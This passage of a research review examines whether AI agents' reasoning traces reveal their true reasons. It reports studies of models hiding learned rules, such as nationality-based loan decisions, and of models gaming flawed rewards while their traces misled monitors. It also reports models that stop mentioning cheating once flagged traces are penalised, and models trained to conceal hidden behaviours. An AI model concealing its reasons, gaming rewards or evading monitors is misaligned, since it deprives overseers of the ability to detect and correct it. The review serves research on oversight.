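| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. Each confidence figure is based on only 11 answers, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. One likely reason for the increase is that the display relied on the agent's own claims. If the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark.

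Participants in the two studies had different tasks. VibeTrace's questions had answers in the record, and a clear layout helped people find them. In the web study, the record could be wrong, so people had to check it against the facts. In an earlier study by the same team, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Error detection was also lowest with the flow chart, the display that emphasised the process most.

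### What has to change for language-model agents

Researchers can't simply repeat the Ms. Pac-Man study with transcripts, partly because people find fluent text more convincing than a heatmap. Participants in that study rated the next-action sentences higher than the saliency maps for confidence, ease and understanding, although accuracy was near chance for both. Participants in the SySLLM study also preferred written summaries to videos, but the summaries didn't help them identify agents significantly better. A study of traces therefore needs to record participants' confidence in every answer. It also helps to include a convincing but false text, such as a trace that another agent wrote before making the same proposal.

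Readers can also solve the agent's task themselves. Few people can work out which way a game network will move, but anyone can guess that a rebooking agent will propose a cheap flight on the right day. In Hong and Roth's study, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to one type of changed question 82% of the time before seeing an explanation. Many participants in the web study repeated the agent's search in their own browsers. If a study uses only cases in which the agent behaves sensibly, it may mostly measure participants' common sense. Researchers need a comparison group that sees no explanation, and enough cases in which the agent does something a sensible person would not.

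Length is another problem. The software-engineering runs that Zhang describes averaged roughly 100,000 words, which would take more than six hours to read. People rarely read such records in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking. A study would be more realistic if it limited participants' time and recorded which parts they opened, instead of making them read every line.

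Nobody knows the true goal of an ordinary trained model, so researchers can check guesses about a model's goal only if they built that goal in. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. A language-model investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

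The best tool led the investigator to the right behaviour in 83–87% of attempts when the models had learned it from documents describing it. When the models had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the tool's advantage over ordinary questioning largely disappeared. *Would this change your answer?* adds that narrow training often leaves odd content in a model's internal activity, which tools can detect, while behaviours that arise naturally don't seem to. Researchers should therefore build in the same goal by more than one method, and treat built-in goals as probably easier to find than those that arise naturally.

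### A study of the rebooking agent

The following design applies these lessons to the question of whether the rebooking agent's trace helps people understand it.

1. *Train agents with known rules.* Starting from one model, train some agents to propose the cheapest flight within the customer's limit, some the earliest flight, some a particular airline and some the last flight in the search results. Make three copies for each rule, using different training methods, for a total of 12 agents. Reward only the proposal, so that the training doesn't dictate what the trace should contain.
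2. *Check that they learned the rules.* Give each agent new requests in which the four rules lead to four different flights. Keep the agent only if it follows its own rule at least 95% of the time, and train a replacement otherwise.
3. *Choose the runs.* Draw eight ordinary requests at random and record every agent's run on all eight.
4. *Divide the readers.* Recruit 672 people and show each of them one agent. A quarter read its transcripts with the reasoning traces, a quarter read the same transcripts without the traces, and a quarter read a one-page summary that a language model wrote from the full transcripts. The rest get only a description of the agent's job. Everyone has the same time limit.
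5. *Ask for a description.* The readers explain in their own words how the agent chooses, before they see any list of possible rules.
6. *Ask for predictions.* They predict its proposal for 12 new requests in which each rule leads to a different flight, and state how likely they are to be right.
7. *Ask for the goal and some decisions.* They choose the agent's rule from the list of four. They then approve or stop six more proposals, two of which exceed the customer's limit, with the same kind of material as before.
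8. *Ask for ratings last.* They rate how well they understand the agent and how useful the material was.

The main measure is the difference in prediction accuracy between people who read transcripts with traces and people who read the same transcripts without them. Each person contributes one score, their average over 12 predictions, so that related answers aren't counted as independent. With 168 people in each group and scores that typically vary by 20 points from person to person, the study would usually detect a difference of about 6 points. Each person answers the goal question only once, so the difference there would need to be about 15 points to be detected as reliably. Because people who see the same agent may make similar mistakes, the analysis should also check that the result holds across the 12 agents.

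The researchers should write down beforehand what would count against the trace. It fails if readers who have it predict no better than readers who don't, or if it makes them more confident in their wrong predictions. They also need to report each rule separately, as these invented results for two of the rules show:

| Material | Accuracy: price-checking agents | Accuracy: list-order agents | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
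|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job description only | 60% | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| Transcripts without traces | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Transcripts with traces | 90% | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| Summary | 85% | 15% | 50% | 80% |

The traces don't change average accuracy, because they raise it by 20 points for the price-checking agents, whose reasons are true, and lower it by 20 points for the list-order agents, whose traces also mention price. Readers with traces are overconfident by 25 points, compared with 5 for readers without them. With these numbers, showing people the traces improves their predictions only if more than half of the agents they meet give true reasons.

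Readers given only a job description assume that the agent will choose a cheap flight, so they predict the price-checking agents fairly well without knowing anything else about them. If the researchers had tested only those agents and compared readers who saw the traces with readers who saw no material, they would have reported a gain of 30 points, only 10 of which could have come from the tool calls and messages.

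A good result would not establish that the agent's own account of itself was responsible. To test this, the researchers could add a fifth group that reads traces another model wrote for the same proposals, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations. If that group predicts equally well, the original traces are useful but contain no special knowledge of the agent.

### Can a language model take the participants' place?

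A language model can make thousands of predictions in an afternoon, without the expense of recruiting 672 people. In Hong and Roth's study, an LLM judge gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Explanations also helped the judges much more than they helped people. They raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for a weaker judge, 15 for a stronger one and 2 for people. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the judges saw more questions and explanations from more models. The judges could also decline to predict when they had too little information, so part of their gain probably came from attempting more questions. Still, anyone who had tested only the judges would have expected explanations to help people much more than they did.

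The choice of judge can reverse a result, and a researcher who used only one judge would not notice. *Would this change your answer?* reports that some explanations helped weak models predict another model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Running one judge many times doesn't replace a varied group of people, either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models in a task where they chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. The task did not involve explanations, but the results suggest that 168 runs of one judge would give a much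 narrower range of answers than 168 people.

Judges are more useful for preparing a study. They can show which requests are too easy to predict without an explanation, and whether a summary contains enough information to tell the four rules apart. If several strong judges can't identify the list-order agents from a summary, people probably can't either. But a summary that works for judges may still fail for people, because a judge can read every line of eight transcripts without getting tired. A judge's stated confidence also doesn't indicate how persuasive a person would find the text.

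In some cases the judge is the intended reader. Developers already use language models to monitor transcripts that no person will read. For that purpose, a test with the same judge, instructions and kind of transcript directly measures what developers care about, and human participants would be a substitute for the model.

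## What training does to an agent's own explanation

A developer who tests a monitor on the rebooking agent's transcripts has to test the monitor again after further training, because training changes the agent's traces as well as its actions. By contrast, an Atari agent's reward doesn't depend on its saliency map, so training can't teach the agent to produce a more convincing one.

### Where the pressure comes from

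The reward may depend on the outcome alone, or a grader may also evaluate the trace, as DeepSeek's safety model did. Rewarding short or polished answers can indirectly change the trace too, because the same weights produce both.

Suppose the list-order agent sometimes writes "I take the last flight" and sometimes writes about the price, but makes the same proposal either way. If only the booking earns a reward, both traces earn the same on average, and training has no reason to prefer the true one. Now suppose that a grader deducts 0.01 when it reads the true reason, because the reason looks careless. In a group of 16 successful runs, eight with each kind of trace, the scores are 0.99 and 1. The standard deviation is only 0.005, so DeepSeek's formula gives the true reason an advantage of −1 and the invented one +1. If only four of the 16 runs had succeeded, the same deduction would have changed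 an advantage by about 0.02. A tiny penalty on the trace therefore matters most once the agent has mastered the task and little else distinguishes its runs. (Some versions of the method skip the division by the standard deviation and so avoid this effect.)

### When only the outcome earns a reward

When no grader reads the trace, a model has no incentive to hide its reasons, and writing them out might help it reach the right answer, so one might expect the trace to be informative.

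The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that finished reasoning models usually didn't mention the hints they used. They also tracked how often a model acknowledged using hints during outcome-based training. The rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off at about 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the six environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

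Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined whether the early improvement is general in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small models on different kinds of problem and had a monitor read the traces. Their score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly does not flag, so a monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72. The table gives the average gains on part of their test set.

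| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between the columns comes partly from how the gains are calculated. The early gain compares the best of several checkpoints with a single starting point, which favours a high number, while the later gain is measured from that best checkpoint. The differences between types of problem are harder to explain this way. Xiong and colleagues also found that better scores went with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning, so the traces had apparently become easier to monitor without the answers depending on them more.

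The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), in which Guan and colleagues measured much larger models. They found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading models of the time did not materially reduce monitorability. A developer could match a larger model's ability with a smaller model that reasons for longer and get more monitorable traces, although this takes more computation.

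A model may still not mention a particular habit that it learned in training. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter chat model for approving every loan to a Canadian and rejecting every loan to an American. The prompt told the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay. The model learned the nationality rule within about 150 training steps. After training, it followed the rule for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants but never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in a routine description of the applicant.

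In one pair of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's nationality, the applicant spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this shortfall a minor concern and approved the loan when he was Canadian, but warned of financial strain and rejected it when he was American.

The researchers then kept traces that did not mention nationality and swapped the nationality in the prompt. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so most of nationality's influence passed through the trace, as in the thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues. The model wrote a favourable or unfavourable assessment and followed it, rather than deciding first and adding the text afterwards, but the assessment did not mention that nationality had influenced it.

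The study also suggests why training did not correct this. When the rule used another attribute, such as age or occupation, the model became more likely to cite that attribute if citing it had been associated with correct answers before training, and less likely if it had been associated with wrong ones. Outcome rewards seem to strengthen or weaken existing habits of explanation, so they have nothing to strengthen if a model never cites nationality. The nationality result may be an extreme case, because chat models have usually been trained to avoid such reasons. The study also tested only one model.

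*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) extended this to flawed rewards in three tasks. Models were asked to stay under a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it, asked to compare two responses fairly but rewarded for preferring Google's Gemini, and asked for correct code but rewarded for code that failed at least one test. Control models saw the same prompts with the correct rewards. By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards exploited them in 87% of runs on average, while the control models produced such outputs in 5%. A monitor flagged only 18% of the exploiting runs. Some models planned in their traces to stay within the word limit, then wrote three times the permitted length.

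The monitor saw the task and the trace but not the output, so the 18% measures how much the trace alone reveals. Counting the words in the output would have caught every violation of the limit, but that doesn't help with tasks whose output is harder to check.

Baker and colleagues, in contrast, found that advanced models usually did write out the complicated exploits they had learned in programming tasks. Complexity may explain much of the difference, as the argument by Emmons and colleagues would suggest, because a model may need a plan to get around a set of software tests but can approve Canadians in one step.

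### When a grader reads the trace

If a monitor can catch cheating by reading traces, developers may be tempted to penalise a model for the traces the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues found that this can teach the model to keep cheating but stop writing about it.

Developers have also let graders see traces by mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that this happened in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models, though not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but says it cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid grading traces.

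Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the traces, and the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected training. These results removed about 80% of the reviewer's concern, but the reviewer described a case that both tests would miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the traces a grader sees, and the grader marks down only those. The grader saw 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so the penalty would affect 0.0015% of them. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) In a training run of ten trillion tokens, which the reviewer considers possible, that would be 150 million tokens. The model might learn to omit such thoughts while its traces remained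 equally informative about everything the score covers.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which grading the traces failed to change them, and nearly all of these had more affected samples than any of the released models. But the experiments targeted properties such as how confident a trace sounds, and a rare remark about a model's goals might disappear with far fewer affected samples. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at roughly 3%. The reviewer also noted that such a model's traces would probably still reveal a harmful action when it attempted one, so the main loss would be early evidence of its goals.

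Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the traces to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. At a rate of 8%, that sample would almost certainly include an exposed trace. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so the same sample would have at most a 1% chance of catching it. A better test for rare errors is to change only the trace in many recorded runs and see whether the reward changes. Like moving the bricks in Breakout, this is an intervention, but it tests the reward function rather than the agent.

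### Pressure from answers and from length

Keeping graders away from traces may not be enough to stop training from changing them. Redwood Research guesses that training on outputs has changed the traces of Anthropic's models more than the accidental grading did. These models sometimes reason in the part of the response meant for the user, where graders do see it, and may not sharply distinguish that part from the trace. A model that learns to sound careful in its answers could then sound careful in its traces too. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out. No one has yet reliably measured the size of either effect.

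The evidence about length is better. Developers reward short traces because long ones cost money, but the missing text might include the real reasons. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a hard limit on length, a target length in the prompt or a bonus for being shorter than other responses to the same question. They tested the traces with Mayne and colleagues' measure of how much a trace helps another model predict answers to related questions. This normalised gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In one of those 11, traces became about 70% shorter and the gain fell from 38.4% to around 21%. In one of the other four, traces became 65% shorter and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

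Changes in the models' consistency tracked these results much better than changes in length did. One model originally predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target length, it answered yes for only about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main risk, so they described a rule that the model no longer followed reliably. The normalised gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

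Monitors could still detect the influence of a user's opinion or a misleading medical hint in most settings, since a model can admit to that influence in one sentence. Detection got worse when training compressed the traces very heavily. The drop in detection depended on how much shorter the traces had become than the same model's originals, so a model with fairly long traces could be harder to monitor than one with short traces.

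### Training models to disclose their reasons

If rewards can make traces less informative by accident, they might also make them more informative on purpose. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for mentioning a factor exactly when it changed the answer:

1. Ask the model why Jordan "stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report", and record its answer.
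2. Insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. In other examples, insert a hint such as a teacher's opinion.
3. Give the model its second answer and have it write 16 explanations.
4. Give each explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if it omits the insertion and the answer stayed the same. Otherwise the reward is 0.

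Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them scores only 0.5 on average.

The correlation between whether an inserted word influenced the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it reached 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.536 would mean that about 77% of the explanations were right. Cheah and colleagues report higher correlations for hints, 0.664 and 0.607, but they give the same two numbers for a different experiment, in which models only had to say, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. One pair is probably a copying error. Models trained on the yes-or-no task could often detect an influence but still left it out of their explanations, so detection and disclosure seem to need separate training.

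The results are promising but limited. Before training, Cheah and colleagues worked out which insertions mattered, and they never updated those labels, although training may have changed how the model answers. Some of the gain could come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels. The model also wrote each explanation after its decision, in a fresh context, so the experiment doesn't show that the same reward would improve a trace that an agent writes before it acts.

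In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model's reasoning traces directly. They add a cue, such as the user's opinion, to a question. A second model then reads the trace and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, and training favours the new trace over the old one. On a set of logic questions, a monitor caught 87% of the answers influenced by the cue, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%.

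In one example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and gave reasons of its own. After training, it argued in its trace that eating the donut was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to her perspective, and then answered that it wasn't unacceptable. The model still deferred to her, but a reader could now see this in the trace.

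Jia and colleagues change the training update and keep the reward the same. One version stops training from strengthening the direct connections between the prompt and the answer, so the model learns to pass information through the trace. In their tests on arithmetic with hints and on code repair, this made shortcuts more visible in the traces. The method also adds no grader that the model could learn to satisfy. But the loan model already passed most of nationality's influence through its trace without ever mentioning nationality, so this method can't guarantee disclosure either.

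Yan and Hewitt add a description of what the reward favours to the prompt during training. A language model produces this description by studying runs with high and low rewards. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model began to write "We need to produce buggy solution".

### Text that satisfies the test

A model trained on a measure of faithfulness may learn to write whatever the measure rewards. Cheah and colleagues detect a mention by searching for forms of the inserted word, so a denial such as "the word 'secretly' did not affect my answer" would count as disclosing its influence. They checked for two ways of gaming the measure. They found no increase in copying from the prompt, but the explanations did get shorter, especially when they omitted the inserted word. Shorter explanations lower the risk of a wrong mention but also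 give the reader less information.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used a reward that is even easier to satisfy without giving true reasons. Its agent follows a conversation and decides whether to speak. A correct decision gets a 30% bonus if cutting the agent's reasoning short would have changed it. An agent could get the bonus by putting off its decision until the last sentence, whatever the earlier sentences contained. Cutting the reasoning may also change how the model operates. The untrained model interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it gave no reasoning, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. A changed decision may therefore show only that the agent needed some reasoning, not that it used what it wrote.

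Defenders of this kind of training can reply that researchers should keep some tests out of it, because a model that improves only on the trained measure has probably learned the test. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on one measure at a time and checked the others, including Lanham and colleagues' four ways of editing a trace. Training on one of those four improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with about 36 expected by chance. But training models to respond to inserted mistakes made them worse at keeping their answer after a paraphrase of the trace in 8 of 12 cases.

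Gains transferred more reliably when training used a measure that makes the model forget the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Training on this measure also improved scores on the other kind of measure in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. This measure may be harder to satisfy through wording alone, because it alters the model's weights rather than its text.

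Training has also carried over poorly to some held-out tests. Hase and Potts's training worked on new cues that favoured an answer, but hardly at all on cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Monitors' scores rose from 34% to 72% for favourable cues, but only from 53% to 57% for unfavourable ones. This score is the square root of the one Xiong and colleagues use. Cheah and colleagues found that training on inserted words helped slightly with hints in one model and not in the other.

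The reply therefore works only for failures that somebody thinks to test. Training with professors' opinions and answer keys might not change the list-order agent's remarks about price, and a held-out set of more opinions would not reveal this. Even when a failure is tested, as Mohammad and colleagues prove, two models can respond identically to every change in the test although only one uses its trace. A held-out test also stops being held out if developers keep choosing the training method that scores best on it.

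### Which classical lessons change

Greydanus and colleagues could test a saliency method on agents with known "hint pixels" and then apply it to other agents with some confidence, but a test of a trace covers only one version of one model. Xiong and colleagues' scores changed considerably within 300 training steps, so a developer needs to repeat the test after each round of training, even one meant only to make the model cheaper.

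A plausible trace also calls for a different kind of suspicion than a plausible saliency map. The saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues criticised produced convincing maps because they outlined the objects in the picture, and nobody had selected them for fooling people. If a grader rewarded sensible-looking reasons, training may have selected for traces that fool people. How much to trust a trace therefore depends partly on what the graders could see during training, which no transcript shows. Developers know this or can find out, but outsiders have to rely on them to report it.

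Atrey and colleagues' advice to test explanations by intervention holds up better, because the agent can't pass such a test by writing a better reason. If the developer swaps the two fares and the list-order agent still proposes the last flight, it fails the test whatever it says about price. But if she then trains the agent on swapped fares, it may learn to handle that one change, and she will need to test it with a different one.

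Once an agent has been trained to avoid a monitor's flags, a drop in flags does not by itself show that the agent behaves better. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of the rebooking agent's traces for planning to skip the customer's consent, and the developer adds a penalty for flagged traces. The flags fall to 1%. If the booking logs show that the agent now changes 1% of bookings without consent, the penalty has worked. If the logs still show 10%, the agent behaves as it did before, and the monitor now misses most of the violations.

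## Competing views on where research effort should go

When a monitor stops catching violations, a developer can try to make the agent's traces informative again, search its logs, or look inside the network. Researchers disagree about which of these deserves most of their time. Others want to go on explaining robots, game players and other agents that write no reasoning at all. Five questions help to compare these positions:

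- *Decision*: what would a developer do differently because of the explanation?
- *Refutation*: could a test show that the explanation is false?
- *Cost*: how much computation or reading does each run take?
- *Durability*: does the explanation, or the tool behind it, still work after further training?
- *Access*: does anyone need the model's weights to produce it?

### Keep reasoning traces informative and read them

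Korbak and colleagues, among others, want developers to protect the trace and monitor it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to focus on traces. It defines reasoning as a search in which a system chooses each step based on the previous one and stops when it meets some condition, so the number of steps depends on the problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so a long enough search has to pass through the trace. An idealised model that writes t tokens can carry out any computation of t steps.

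A model's final answer gives little information about how the model searched for a solution. A model can name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof just by recalling the term "appeal to ignorance". A model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, while one that has seen only three may have to work it out. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade the faithfulness and validity of reasoning traces as well as final answers.

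Their argument is about problems of growing length, so it doesn't establish how much a particular model can do before it writes anything. That amount seems to be rising. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

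Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning internally. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), he also said Claude Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its reasoning trace on request better than its predecessors. But he thinks developers can still catch specific acts, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, by strengthening the monitoring models as the agents improve.

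This reply works best for acts that leave other evidence. A stronger monitor might detect a forbidden network connection even if the trace were empty, but it can't recover a reason the agent never wrote down. Research on traces is therefore more useful for detecting long, complicated plans than small biases and habits.

### Explain whole runs from transcripts

A second approach is to explain an agent's behaviour from the full record of its runs, and Transluce and the UK's AI Security Institute have built tools for this. An agent's failures often develop over many steps, and the log of its actions and their results is available even when its stated reasons are false.

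Research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents offers little help with explaining whole runs. Saulières counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. Saulières suggests that researchers carried over habits from earlier work on explaining classifiers. A classifier makes separate decisions, so there is no sequence to explain.

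Developers already use this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify training. The company also runs fixed tests and has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour.

However, a transcript shows only what an agent did in one setting, and models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic. They can also be too optimistic, if models behave better when they recognise a test. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so test transcripts may help a developer choose between two models even if they give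 the wrong failure rate for both.

Critics also object that transcripts don't show why an agent failed. A developer can often learn more by changing the agent's situation, but only if she already suspects what to change.

### Study internal computation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (2026), want the field to study how agents form plans. They distinguish surface-level failures, such as a malformed reservation number, from trajectory-level failures, in which each step looks sensible but the agent has committed to the wrong plan. Never considering connecting flights would be a trajectory-level failure.

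They argue that existing tools rest on three assumptions that agents violate:

- *The cause is in a few places.* An agent's decision may depend on many parts of the network and of a long input.
- *Researchers can compare two nearly identical runs.* If they change the rebooking agent's proposal, the customer replies differently and the runs diverge.
- *Everything important happens inside the model.* The same computation can succeed or fail depending on whether another customer has just taken the last seat.

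One case study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web-browsing agent and covered 2,071 actions from 300 episodes. The prompt listed the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of the time the model chose an action that wasn't listed, such as using a search box that didn't exist.

Aghzal and colleagues first strengthened or weakened parts of the network. The best combination corrected 8.9% of the invalid actions but made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of invalid actions would fall only from 32.6% to 31.3%. They then tried to build matched pairs of runs by removing the model's correct choice from the list of actions. This produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases, because the model usually picked another valid one.

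A probe did better, predicting invalid actions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model wrote its first token. This AUC means that the probe ranked a random invalid case above a random valid one 80% of the time. Steering the model by shifting its internal activity along the direction the probe had learned removed up to 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid, which would bring the overall share of invalid actions down to about 9.6%. Both the probe and the steering worked much less well when the format of the action list changed, even though the task was the same.

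Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the standard tools give only partial insight, and emphasise the 8.9%. The steering result suggests a more favourable reading, since a partial explanation prevented most of the errors as long as the format stayed the same. The case study is also weak evidence about planning, because the probe shows that the error was predictable before the model started writing that action, but not that it began several steps earlier. A short program could catch all these errors by checking the action against the list, so a developer wouldn't need an explanation to block them. The errors are useful for research because they are easy to identify.

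For harder cases, Aghzal and colleagues want benchmarks in which the cause of a failure is known, and methods that follow a model's beliefs from step to step. They also call for tests of many components together, better ways to construct comparison runs, and features learned from agents' own data. Resampling already partly solves the problem of constructing comparison runs, because it compares the outcomes of many continuations instead of matching two runs.

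Two of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

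One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

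The reward does not require the descriptions to be true in their ordinary English sense. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, like the shifted numbers in Levy and colleagues' example. In earlier tests, tools of this kind also did little to help a predictor work out what would change a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. These checks make the individual findings more credible, but an auditor would have to repeat them for each new finding.

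Some researchers dispute that full explanations are out of reach. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and had trained additional networks to separate them. According to the blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams got different maps of the same model, and the resulting maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the original conclusion was mostly wrong and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. In an old image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

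Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but thinks some of the excitement went too far. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still need to learn how thousands of them combine over a 64-turn run. Cammarata's result would make that easier, because researchers could study the network itself instead of an approximation.

### Continue explaining agents that write no reasoning

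A robot controller trained by reinforcement learning has no reasoning trace to preserve, so its developers still need methods from explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières says that field needs comparisons between methods, better metrics, more user studies and usable interfaces. Of 238 works directly about explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 included a user study.

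Saulières also recommends borrowing from statistical model checking, which estimates from samples how reliably a policy obeys a stated rule. For example, if a robot never enters a forbidden area in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of entry is probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper limit), provided the runs resemble its normal use. This estimate could help someone decide whether to use the robot, although it would not explain the robot's behaviour.

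Admoni has a research programme that brings language models into this field as explainers. One half covers written summaries of game agents. The other half tries to measure whether a language model's explanation of its own decision is faithful:

1. Estimate how much each feature of the input influenced the decision.
2. Estimate how much each feature influenced the text of the explanation.
3. Compare the two sets of scores.

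Suppose that airline, fare and departure time contribute 60%, 30% and 10% to a flight recommendation, but 10%, 70% and 20% to its explanation. The airline ranks first for the decision and last for the explanation, and the rank correlation between the two is −0.5. Admoni found that comparing ranks gave a more reliable signal than comparing scores, and that agreement between decision and explanation was only weakly related to whether the model's answers were correct. Training on preferred explanations improved the agreement without making the model worse at its tasks.

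The two halves of the programme complement each other because fluent summaries are hard to check, as Admoni acknowledges, and a measure of faithfulness could help. The check would be incomplete, because the scores cover only the features the researcher chose. They would miss the influence of list order, for example, unless the researcher included it. A model could also mention the right features but misdescribe how it used them. Developers who train on the measure would need separate tests to confirm any improvement. Estimating influence also takes a lot of computation, because it requires many altered inputs.

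Admoni's next project, ReThink, uses a language model to rank or refine the actions that an existing policy proposes, and to give reasons. This could improve the agent without retraining it. But the reasons would at best explain why the language model ranked one proposal highest, not why the policy made those proposals.

### The positions compared

| | Traces | Transcripts | Internal computation | Agents without traces |
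|---|---|---|---|---|
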